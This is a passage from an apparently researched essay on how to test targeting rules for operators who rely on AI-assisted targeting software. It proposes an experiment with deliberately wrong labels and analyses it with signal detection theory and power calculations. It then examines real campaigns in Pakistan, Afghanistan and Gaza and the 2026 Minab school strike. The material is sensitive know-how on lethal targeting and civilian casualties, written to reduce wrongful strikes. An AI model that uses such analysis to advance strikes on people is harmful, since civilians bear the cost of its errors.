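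This comparison shows which source people prefer. But operators can distrust software in general and still approve the strikes it gets wrong. To test whether a rule prevents those strikes, researchers need cases where they know the software is wrong.

### One rule in three versions

In the test proposed here, every participant plays an operator who watches short clips of people and decides whether to approve a strike on each. All participants learn that they may strike fighters and must not strike civilians. Two of the three groups also get this rule:

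> Do not approve a strike unless you are reasonably certain that the person is a fighter. If you are in doubt, hold fire.

A computer randomly assigns people to three groups. For the first group, the text continues, "You owe this to the people on your screen. Breaking the rule carries no penalty." For the second, it continues, "You owe this under the law of war. Breaking the rule carries a penalty." The third group reads a passage of the same length about the controls. Everyone reads the text on a screen, because soldiers may respond differently to the same words depending on whether they come from a lawyer or a corporal.

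The legal version changes the reason for the rule and adds a penalty. These also come together when an officer has to choose between a moral duty and an enforceable law, so three groups are enough for the practical question. But if the legal version works better, the result won't show whether respect for the law or fear of the penalty was responsible. To separate the two, a fourth group could read that the law of war requires the rule but that breaking it carries no penalty.

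Participants need to face a real penalty for breaches. They can't be court-martialed for ordering a strike on an actor in a film, and a pretend court martial would mostly test whether they play along. A military lawyer could instead review a sample of each participant's strikes and deduct money from their payment for breaches, though this is still a far milder penalty than prison.

### What happens in a session

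1. Participants practise on 20 clips without any software labels, and learn after each one whether they were right.
2. They read their version of the rule and a report on how the software did in testing. Half of each group, chosen at random, get a truthful report that 80 labels in 100 were correct. The others get a misleading report that 98 in 100 were correct.
3. They answer a short quiz on the rule and the report.
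4. They judge 120 new clips. For each one they record a first impression, see the software's label, and then strike or hold fire. Half the clips allow 7 seconds and half allow 20. Participants don't learn whether they were right.
5. They answer the quiz again and estimate how many of the labels were correct.
6. The researchers explain the whole study, including the misleading report.

The 120 clips divide like this:

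| | Software labels the person a threat | Software labels the person no threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 real threats | 48 (right) | 12 (wrong) |
| 60 protected people | 12 (wrong) | 48 (right) |

The most important cell contains 12 protected people whom the software labels as threats. A participant who strikes one of them makes the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. The 12 threats that the software fails to label matter too, because operators could miss fewer of them under a rule that makes them distrust every label, and more under a rule that makes them timid.

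Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using software with 80 per cent accuracy in future experiments, after many of their cadets stopped trusting labels once they noticed a mistake. Armies would want more accurate software, but testing it would make the experiment longer. At 95 per cent accuracy, researchers would need 480 clips to get 12 protected people with wrong labels, and the decisions alone could take nearly two hours, compared with 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

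The misleading report tests the weakness of a rule that depends on what operators believe. Threats and protected people are equally common in the clips, so a "threat" label is correct 80 per cent of the time. An operator who thinks the figure is 98 per cent can follow the rule and still strike all 12. If the rule protects people equally well in both halves of the group, operators are probably relying more on what they see than on what they believe about the software.

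Asking for a first impression is standard in research on advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the judge-advisor framework. Some studies measure the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the advice, while others measure how far people move towards the advice on a continuous scale. Recording a first impression lets researchers separate mistakes operators make alone from mistakes the software leads them into. But people who have committed to an answer may resist a label more than they otherwise would. Researchers could check for this by asking for a first impression on a random half of the clips.

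The time limit may also affect whether a rule works. Kahn and colleagues allowed 7 or 10 seconds. Several of the Australian cadets felt that their 20-second clips were too slow, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that the lack of urgency gave cadets time to ignore the labels. Testing the same people at 7 and 20 seconds would show whether a rule that works at the longer limit still works at the shorter one.

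### Who takes part, and whom they see

The best participants are people who already operate targeting systems, followed by officers in training. Members of the public can't identify the targets as well, and a penalty under military law means little to them because they will never be subject to it. Instructors' own students are easy to recruit but may not feel free to refuse, so someone outside the chain of command should do the recruiting. Commanders should never see an individual's results.

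Each actor should appear only once in the clips. The Australian cadets complained that seeing the same actors repeatedly made the task feel unreal. Researchers should also balance ethnicity, sex and clothing across threats and protected people. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, which compared police officers with civilians in a shooting task, participants responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed person was Arab than when the person was white. A rule might reduce wrongful engagements overall but do little for one group of civilians, and researchers could detect that only with a balanced set of clips.

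Some clips should leave it unclear whether the person is a combatant. The survey studies in *What I don't know can hurt you* found that people often assume unidentified bystanders in a war zone are combatants and treat them as acceptable collateral damage. The rule's second sentence, "If you are in doubt, hold fire", is meant to counter this habit, but the experiment would not test it if every clip showed an obvious rifle or an obvious telephone.

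### More cautious, or better at telling people apart?

Suppose operators without the rule strike 90 per cent of real threats and 20 per cent of protected people, while operators with the rule strike 75 per cent and 8 per cent. The rule has prevented more than half of the strikes on protected people, but it has raised missed threats from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can show whether the operators became better at telling threats from protected people or only more reluctant to strike.

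The theory assumes that each clip gives the operator a weak or strong impression of threat. Real threats give stronger impressions on average than protected people do, but there is overlap, because some civilians look dangerous and some fighters look harmless. The operator picks a cut-off and strikes when the impression is above it. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the distance between the average impressions from threats and from protected people. The criterion, written c, measures the position of the cut-off. It is negative when the operator leans towards striking and positive when the operator leans towards holding fire.

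Both come from the hit rate H (the share of real threats struck) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of protected people struck). The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. The formulas, which *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* applies to a shooting task, are:

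**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Without the rule, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. With the rule, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(8%) is −1.41, so d′ is 2.08 and c is 0.37. Sensitivity has hardly moved. The rule made operators more cautious without making them any better at telling fighters from civilians. The table adds two other ways in which a rule could reduce wrongful engagements:

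| | Real threats struck | Protected people struck | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added rule | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| The rule makes operators more cautious | 75% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| The rule makes operators look more carefully | 90% | 8% | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| The rule makes operators drop half their strikes at random | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |

Caution still lowers the share of strikes that hit protected people. With 100 threats and 100 protected people, it falls from 18 per cent (20 of 110) to 10 per cent (8 of 83) when operators raise their cut-off, because they give up their most doubtful strikes first. Operators who drop strikes at random give up strikes on threats and on protected people at the same rate, so their sensitivity falls.

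These numbers also connect with the certainty threshold in the earlier discussion of how sure an operator must be. When threats and protected people are equally common, the certainty at which operators start to strike is

**1 / (1 + e<sup>−c × d′</sup>)**

which gives 39 per cent without the rule and 68 per cent with it. So "reasonably certain" would have meant about 68 per cent to these operators, and a commander who had 90 per cent in mind would need a different wording. The price of the change is easy to work out too. The rule spares 12 protected people and misses 15 more threats, so it is worth having if killing a civilian by mistake is more than 1.25 times as bad as missing a threat.

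Shifts of this kind appear in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice through several interfaces, and the advice was right three-quarters of the time. With one interface they followed 67.8 per cent of the right advice and resisted 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, the figures were 77.4 and 35.4 per cent. The second interface mostly made people more willing to agree. If following advice is treated as a "strike", sensitivity was poor with both interfaces, at about 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Anyone who looked only at the right advice would conclude that the second interface was better.

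Careful operators will often strike no protected people, and d′ then can't be calculated without a correction, because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent. *Psychological impact of mass violence* sets a minimum false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of relevant clips. With 12 clips the minimum is 7.7 per cent. If the true rate were 8 per cent, more than a third of operators would make no mistakes in 12 clips, and the correction would give them the same score as operators whose true rate was 1 per cent. Fitting one statistical model to all operators' decisions is safer than calculating d′ separately for each operator.

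### How many operators the test needs

By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists (the test's power), and accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing one that doesn't (its significance level). If each person makes one decision, and the true rates of wrongful engagement in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is about

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

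where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. To tell 20 per cent from 8 per cent, researchers need 7.85 × 0.2336 / 0.0144, or about 127 people per group. That is the comparison between having the rule and not having it. The comparison between the moral and the legal version is harder, because both groups have the same rule and the difference is probably smaller. To tell 12 per cent from 8 per cent takes about 880 people per group.

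Few armies would lend that many operators for an experiment. Asking each operator for more decisions reduces the number of operators needed, but 12 decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by 12 people, because an operator who fires readily will do so throughout. Statisticians measure this consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if one of a person's decisions doesn't help predict the others and 1 if it predicts them exactly. At a correlation of 0.2, collecting 12 decisions per person multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The experiment then needs 880 × 3.2 / 12, or about 235 people per group.

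| What the researchers want to tell apart | Relevant decisions per person | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% from 8% | 1 | 127 |
| 12% from 8% | 1 | 880 |
| 12% from 8% | 12 | 235 |
| 12% from 8% | 60 | 188 |
| 30% from 26% | 12 | 526 |
| Whether a gap of 4 points disappears when operators get the misleading report | 12 | about 940 |

Asking each participant for 60 decisions instead of 12 reduces the number of people needed by fewer than 50 per group, so there is little point in exhausting participants with the extra decisions. Wrong labels may push both groups' error rates well above 12 per cent, and a gap of four percentage points is harder to detect between higher rates, as the fifth row shows. A small pilot study would show what rates to expect.

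The test in the last row needs the most people because it compares two differences instead of two rates, which takes roughly four times as many. An experiment with 235 people in each of three groups needs 705 in total, three times as many as the West Point study. It could compare the moral and legal versions of the rule but would probably miss a modest effect of the misleading report on how well they work. *Black Box Warfare* had enough participants to test for that effect with only two versions of the rule.

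Finding no difference would also be informative if the experiment is big enough. With 235 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be just under three percentage points either way. If the results were equal, researchers could rule out a large advantage for either version, which would support Parry and Viehoff's view that a rule's content matters more than its legal status. With 50 people per group, researchers could conclude very little from the same result.

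### Checks, debriefing and preregistration

The quiz before the clips should ask participants when they may strike, who would be wronged by a breach, whether a breach carries a penalty, and how many labels in 100 they expect to be correct. Anyone who gets the rule wrong rereads it before continuing. The second quiz, after the clips, shows whether participants still remember the basis of the rule after making 120 decisions.

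Researchers shouldn't drop participants who fail the second quiz. A threat of punishment may be easier to remember than a duty. If so, dropping those who forgot would leave the moral group with only its most conscientious members. The fair comparison counts everyone in the group the computer assigned them to.

The misleading report is a deception, so an ethics committee has to approve it and the researchers have to correct it before participants leave. The software in the experiment should have an invented name, or an operator might go back to work believing a false accuracy figure for a real system. Before correcting the report, researchers should ask whether participants suspected anything. Afterwards, they should let people withdraw their data, offer support to anyone upset at having struck a child on the screen, and ask everyone not to tell their comrades about the deception until the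 study is over.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. It is especially important here because three rules, two reports, two time limits and two kinds of advice make 24 combinations, which allow many comparisons. Researchers who ran 20 unrelated tests on data with no real effects would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result. The plan should name one main comparison, and the obvious choice is between the rates at which the moral and legal groups strike protected people whom the software has labelled as threats. The plan should also commit the researchers to reporting missed threats alongside those rates, so that nobody can present a rule as a success when it merely stopped operators from shooting.

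### What surveys can and cannot show

Cheaper methods answer different questions:

| Method | What participants do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion survey | State their views | Which rules people know and accept | Whether they would follow them |
| Conjoint survey | Rate or choose between descriptions that vary at random | How much each feature counts in their judgement | Whether they would notice that feature in a real case |
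| Simulated shooting task | Decide about images or film | Wrongful engagements, missed threats, and response to wrong advice | How they would act if someone could die |
| Military exercise | Do their normal job with their normal team | Whether the rule survives workload, rank and routine | Small differences between rules, because few crews take part |

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is a good example of a conjoint survey. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology and rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, its precision, how many civilians it would kill, how many soldiers it would save, and who regulated it.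 In a summary for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that nearly a hundred officers gave more than 800 ratings, and says that they were a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military.

He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale is 0.25. These were some of the effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
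| The highest precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of some human control | −0.09 |
| A high contribution to the mission instead of a medium one | +0.05 |

The officers' trust didn't depend on whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or on which other countries used it. They trusted systems under American regulation about as much as those under international regulation. To check that the answers were consistent, Lushenko showed officers the same description before and after the nine others. They gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time.

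The design's strength is that Lushenko varied the features independently, as Dill and Schubiger did in their survey. He could therefore separate the effect of regulation from the effect of civilian deaths. But he measured the officers' trust rather than their restraint. The officers also read facts that an operator would have to work out, as did the soldiers in Bell's survey.

If officers trust a system more because it is regulated, as Lushenko's finding suggests, operators might check its output less once they know that a law governs it. A legal rule could then increase deference to wrong labels while improving people's opinions of the system. Lushenko varied the regulation of the technology, not a rule for its user, so his data can't show whether this happens, but the experiment described above could.

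He also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. This is a reason to be cautious about using cadets as stand-ins for commanders, though cadets are closer in age to many of the future operators.

### Shooting games

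*Exploring Enhanced Military Ethics and Legal Compliance through Automated Insights* (Lekea, Lekeas and Topalnakos, 2023) reports an experiment at the Hellenic Air Force Academy in Greece that came closer to the direct test. In it, 113 second-year cadets played a game in which they saw images of fighters and civilians and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. Fifty-two relied on their training, and the other 61 wore a headset that sounded a sharp alarm when software classified the situation as calling for restraint. The software was right 86 per cent of the time.

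The cadets without the headset shot at people they should have spared in 9 per cent of cases at the easy level, 11 per cent at the medium level and 17 per cent at the hard level. Harder levels had more images and less time for each image, down from 25 seconds to 15, so either fatigue or haste could explain the rise.

Lekea and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for the cadets with the headset, which would show whether the alarm spared anyone. They report instead that 78 per cent of this group followed the software's suggestions and 62 per cent valued the help, while 16 per cent worried that it influenced them too much. They also don't say whether the cadets were divided at random. Even complete figures couldn't show what operators do when software wrongly recommends a strike, because the alarm only prompts restraint. The experiment would be worth repeating with random assignment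 and a count of both kinds of error, because a machine that prompts operators to hold back is a plausible addition to a rule.

Across all the groups in the same study, 76 per cent of participants said they didn't trust AI to make decisions, and participants typically wanted a proven success rate above 95 per cent before they would accept its suggestions. Yet most of the cadets with the headset followed software that was much less accurate than that. They may not have known how accurate it was, but an army that relied on the survey answers would have expected them to ignore it.

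Some games also include too few people who shouldn't be shot. *Examining cognition in action* describes a drill in which participants saw life-size images for one second each, 25 of an armed attacker and 5 of someone unarmed. One mistaken shot therefore changed a person's score for restraint by 20 percentage points. The mix also teaches participants to expect a threat. The researchers did find that laboratory tests of attention predicted performance on combat tasks in augmented reality. This is some reassurance that simple tasks measure something useful, though both settings are artificial.

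### Simulations without victims

No experiment can let participants kill people, so every simulation lacks the real harm that a moral duty is meant to prevent. This could bias a comparison between moral and legal rules. In the proposed test, the legal group faces a small but real penalty, while the moral group owes a duty to actors who are not actually harmed. If the legal rule produces more restraint, the reason may be that the penalty was real while the harm was simulated.

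Researchers could give the moral group something real to care about by tying charity donations to the outcome. Each protected person struck would reduce a donation to a charity for war victims, and each missed threat would reduce a donation to a charity for wounded soldiers. All the groups would have the same arrangement, so it wouldn't favour either rule. Donations are a weak substitute for lives, but they would fix the ratio between the two losses, so researchers could calculate the ideal cut-off and measure how far each group's cut-off was from it.

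Others have added personal danger. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel did a shooting task under the threat of electric shocks. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they were no better or worse at telling friends from foes. Unclear images had a larger effect. They made participants less able to tell the two apart and more inclined to shoot, so participants hit more enemies and more friends. Shocks can imitate a soldier's fear for himself under fire, but they are a poor imitation of the pressures on an operator at a distant base.

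Laboratory experiments also lack the anger of combat. *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* criticises laboratories as "motivationally sanitized", and reports that thoughts of self-protection and thoughts of revenge affect people's detection of enemies and allies differently. An operator who has just watched an ambush kill members of a friendly patrol may apply a rule very differently from a calm participant. Researchers could show half of the participants a film of such an attack before the test and see which version of the rule loses less of its effect.

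Participants also know that somebody is watching, which makes it hard to test Olsthoorn's claim that rules do little without witnesses. Experimenters can partly address this by telling half of each group that a named officer will review their decisions, and the other half that nobody will be able to connect the decisions with them, which has to be true.

Exercises are the tests closest to normal work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations plant mistakes in AI advice to see whether their staff notice. Its main example is healthcare, but a targeting cell could do the same during a training week, using its own software while its own commander presses it to finish the target list. If the crews don't know which targets have planted mistakes, they have less opportunity to act more carefully than usual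 for the test.

Exercises usually produce too few decisions to detect small differences between versions of a rule. Suppose an army can spare 20 crews for each version and plants 12 wrong labels for each crew. That makes 240 decisions per version, but at an intraclass correlation of 0.2 they carry only as much information as 75 independent ones. The army could detect a difference as large as that between 8 per cent and about 25 per cent, but would probably miss a smaller one. It makes sense to compare the versions in the laboratory first, then use exercises to find out whether the better one still works during a normal shift. Testing the same crews again three months later would show whether they still follow the rule when the briefing is no longer fresh.

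## What happened when targeting rules changed in real campaigns

Real campaigns have the victims and pressures that simulations lack, but governments don't assign targeting rules at random. So researchers can only compare civilian deaths before and after a rule changed, then ask what else changed at the same time. The fullest study of this kind covers American drone strikes in Pakistan. It doesn't involve AI, but it shows what happened after a government told its forces to be more certain before striking.

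### Near certainty in Pakistan

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would strike outside active war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The Bush administration had required "reasonable certainty" and accepted some civilian deaths. Obama's policy also required officials to show that the target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, that capture wasn't feasible, and that they were nearly certain of the target's identity.

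Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) report in *Double Standards* that the stricter standard required forces to positively identify a particular target. Before, forces had sometimes struck people for behaving like fighters, for instance young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. Under the stricter standard, commanders also paid more attention to the collateral damage estimate, a computer-aided forecast of who else a strike would hurt, and lawyers examined proposals more closely.

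Drone operators could influence the decision because they had watched the target for a long time. But Raman and colleagues think operators influenced the intelligence assessment less than the analysts did, and much less than the intelligence officer who briefed the commander. Most of the extra scrutiny fell on the intelligence officer, the damage estimate and the lawyer. If the new standard saved lives, it may have done so mainly by stopping proposals before an operator had to decide anything.

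The study uses casualty estimates that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements, taking the midpoint where they differ. It dates the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech:

| Monthly average | Before July 2011 | After July 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians killed | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Share of the dead who were combatants | 69% | 95% |
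| Strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |

(The paper puts the total number of strikes at 351 in its text and 430 in its table. The table's figures are the ones used here.)

Fewer strikes explain only part of the fall in civilian deaths. At the old rate of 2.3 civilians per strike, 3.2 strikes a month would have killed about 7 civilians a month, not 1.7. Combatant deaths per strike fell only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.5. In the previous section's terms, this looks more like better discrimination than dropping strikes at random. However, the study counts everyone not reported as a civilian as a combatant, including people nobody identified, which weakens this evidence.

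### How strong is the estimate?

Raman and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, because a simple average can mislead if deaths were already falling. They fitted one straight line to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. With 22 months on each side, the gap is about 12.6 civilian deaths a month, the source of their headline figure of 12. With four years on each side, it is 8.5.

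The most cautious version of Raman and colleagues' test gives p-values of 0.069 for the shorter window and 0.144 for the longer one. If nothing had changed in July 2011, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time for the shorter window and 14 per cent for the longer one. Both p-values are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A less cautious version gives about 0.03 for both windows, and Raman and colleagues describe the result as statistically significant.

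The choice of July 2011 is a bigger problem. It was based partly on interviews with former officials, who said that the government had introduced the standard 18 to 30 months before the speech, and partly on a search of the casualty data, which placed the break in the trend between May and August 2011. Looking for a month with a sharp fall and then testing that same month makes a large gap more likely even if the rule had no effect.

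Raman and colleagues answer that the interviews and the data agree. But the interviews took place ten years later, and Luke Hartig, one of the two people the paper names, was a principal author of the standard. They also write, for the Modern War Institute, that critics who saw little effect had used the wrong date. Their argument that military guidance spreads quickly down the chain of command fits Pakistan poorly, because the CIA, not the military, led the campaign there.

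Splitting their totals at both dates shows a more gradual change:

| Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the speech in May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

If the near-certainty rule was fully in force from July 2011, strikes under it still killed almost one civilian each on average for nearly two years, and something else must explain the later fall. Two operations in July 2012 account for some of those 83 deaths, but CNA, an American defence research organisation, also found in 2014 that the share of strikes harming civilians fell sharply only in 2013. It put that share at about 8 per cent for all strikes since 2011. Officials may have tightened the rule in stages, or crews may have become more skilled.

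When Raman and colleagues left out the period between July 2011 and the speech, the estimated gap grew to about 15 deaths a month. Leaving it out helps with the uncertainty about the date, but it also puts the two periods nearly two years apart, so other things had more time to change.

### Better drones, fewer targets and Pakistani politics

Several other things did change. Bennett-Jones (2015), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, pointed out that drones could stay in the air longer, missiles carried smaller charges, and years of spending had given the Americans a better picture of militants in the area. Pakistani politics mattered too. The United States suspended strikes for several months after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif complained that the strikes had ruined his attempt to talk to the Taliban. In May 2011, at the start of the period when the trend broke, American commandos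 killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, which badly damaged relations between the two governments.

Raman and colleagues reply that the effect of technology depends on the rule that governs its use, so crews with better drones will still kill civilians if the rule permits it. CNA's work in Afghanistan gives this some support. In 2010 and 2011, drone engagements there were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by crewed aircraft, so drones did not guarantee precision. Still, a smaller warhead kills fewer people nearby regardless of how certain the operator is, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the rule.

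They also considered whether the campaign had run out of important targets. They found no sudden change at the cutoff in the number of strikes or combatant deaths, which they take as evidence against this. But a method that only just detects an 86 per cent fall in civilian deaths could easily miss a smaller change in strikes. The monthly figures also seem to include only months with a strike, so they would not show the effect of a rule that stopped strikes for a whole month.

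One result counts against their explanation. When they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals, they found no significant jump in civilian deaths at the cutoff, although the averages before and after differed. If the rule changed how officials judged each strike, a jump should have appeared in this test. But civilian deaths per strike vary enormously, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

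The paper's estimate that the policy prevented 320 civilian deaths comes from a simulation that assigns the death tolls of earlier strikes to later ones and counts the whole difference as the policy's effect, so it isn't separate evidence of that effect.

The fall in deaths was large and real, and a stricter standard probably contributed, but the figure of "12 deaths a month" makes the size of that contribution look much more certain than it is.

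### What the stricter rule cost

Nobody has counted the real threats that went unstruck under the near-certainty standard. In the Brookings commentary *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*, Raman and colleagues report that a policy analyst told them the standard led to "missed opportunities". They reply that a strict rule at least makes officials prove that they missed something. They also note that no terrorist attack from Pakistan reached the United States. This is weak reassurance, because a militant who was spared could have killed people in Pakistan or Afghanistan instead.

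The standard was command policy that no court enforced. Raman and colleagues quote the historian Samuel Moyn, who called the deliberations behind it "little more than self-regulation", and the lawyer Jameel Jaffer, who objected that the "law" officials invoked was their own. The Pakistani figures suggest that self-regulation can still save lives when the president cares about it and officials can withhold approval.

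The near-certainty standard is also easy to limit or abandon. When the United States began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, the White House explained that the standard applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". Soon after taking office in 2017, President Trump went back to reasonable certainty. President Biden then introduced temporary limits similar to Obama's, although the 2021 Kabul strike seems to have been an exception to them.

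### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, unlike in Pakistan, the Americans had ground troops calling for air support, and a stricter rule could put those troops in danger.

General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive in July 2009 that restricted air strikes, artillery and mortars. He told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. He admitted that this would put his troops at some risk but argued that turning the population against them would be more dangerous. People came to call the approach "courageous restraint".

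Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that McChrystal's forces went from killing or wounding about 4 civilians per 100 combat incidents to about 2. Over the same months, insurgents hurt about 15 civilians per 100 incidents, with no clear change.

Dividing by combat incidents adjusts for the amount of fighting, but it can make the rule look more effective than it was. If fighting doubled and the force hurt as many civilians as before, the rate would halve. Fighting did increase that summer, so the totals are a useful check. In the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

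The rate began to fall in late May, more than a month before McChrystal signed the directive. Felter and Shapiro link the fall to when the force's commander began to stress that civilian casualties threatened the mission. Their figures are four-week averages, which blur the dates, but too little to explain the gap. Troops seem to have responded to their commander's concern before they received the directive.

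This makes it hard to tell why soldiers showed restraint. McChrystal's main argument was that restraint would help win the war, not that soldiers owed it to Afghans or would be punished without it. A Ranger commander said his men understood why the directive mattered but complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble with senior leaders. McChrystal thought the soldiers who really understood were those who spent a long time among Afghans.

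### Whether restraint endangered the troops

Many soldiers thought the directive put them in danger. "Courageous restraint is a lot easier to say than to implement," a British sergeant complained. In one case, Rangers came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one was seriously wounded. Their weapons couldn't get through the walls, so they asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter. Their superiors refused and told them to withdraw.

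General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive. He made protecting Afghan civilians and protecting troops equal moral imperatives, stressed the right of self-defence, and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions. This ban suggests that some commanders had been enforcing a stricter rule than McChrystal had written. A rule can become stricter as it passes down to the operator, because each officer adds a margin to stay out of trouble.

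Raman and colleagues go further than the complaints and write that McChrystal's initiative saved more civilians but led to more American casualties, citing Felter and Shapiro. But Felter and Shapiro describe particular incidents and soldiers' anger, and don't estimate how many troops died because of the directive. American losses could also have risen because McChrystal had asked for 40,000 more troops and fighting was increasing.

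Some evidence suggests that restraint also protected troops. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces hurt civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. Tips from the public also fell. A study by McChrystal's advisers found that attacks in Afghanistan stayed higher for 14 weeks after such incidents.

A platoon that is denied a missile takes the risk today, while the soldiers who benefit from the restraint may be in another unit next month. The limits on firepower also protected the Taliban. Total Afghan civilian deaths rose that year even though the force's own record improved. The Taliban caused most of those deaths, and Felter and Shapiro think the protection they gained from the limits probably contributed to the rise.

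### Casualty limits in Gaza

Israel, by contrast, loosened its targeting rules after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom the Lavender system had marked. The officers said the army had accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders, and that in earlier wars it had accepted none when it targeted junior militants.

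The officers also said that the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must check each target independently and officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said it had followed the law and that the war was hardly comparable to others.

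Public argument about Lavender has concentrated on its errors, but the casualty limit may have mattered more. Suppose that an army strikes 100 names, that 10 of them are civilians, and that each strike kills an average of five bystanders, well below the reported limit. The strikes kill 10 people by mistaken identity and 500 bystanders. Improving the list from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, so that nine more fighters take the place of nine civilians, would spare nine people. Reducing the average number of bystanders from five to four would spare 100. (The average is invented, and a limit of 15 or 20 doesn't mean that a typical strike killed that many.)

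Comparing deaths per strike in Gaza before and after October 2023 can't show how much of the increase came from the looser limits, because the army also changed its war aims, the number and kind of its targets, the rank of the officers who could approve strikes, and its use of software, all within days. Some of these changes also depended on one another. For example, a long list of junior militants is of little use if the army is not allowed to strike them at home, and looser limits have less effect without such a list.

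### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, including at least 120 children. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that American military investigators had attributed the strike, in preliminary findings, to a "targeting error" based on long-outdated coordinates. This contradicted President Trump, who had said that Iran was responsible.

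The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. But the analyst recorded it in a system that didn't connect to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation.

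People disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March, Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September, CCTV's summary listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

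These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake years earlier, and other people failed to catch it because they thought the software would. This was an omission error, like those in the flight-simulator experiments. The recent experiments on military targeting mostly tested whether people follow a wrong recommendation, so they wouldn't show how often operators take the absence of a warning to mean that someone has checked.

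It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to choosing targets in general. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) says Claude helped identify points of interest and did not directly create targets.

A certainty standard or a ban on striking schools probably would not have helped while staff trusted a file that listed the building as military. A better safeguard would be a rule about the age of the evidence, such as "do not approve a fixed target until an analyst has compared this month's imagery with the image in the file". That comparison would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor notes that analysts can make such comparisons, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

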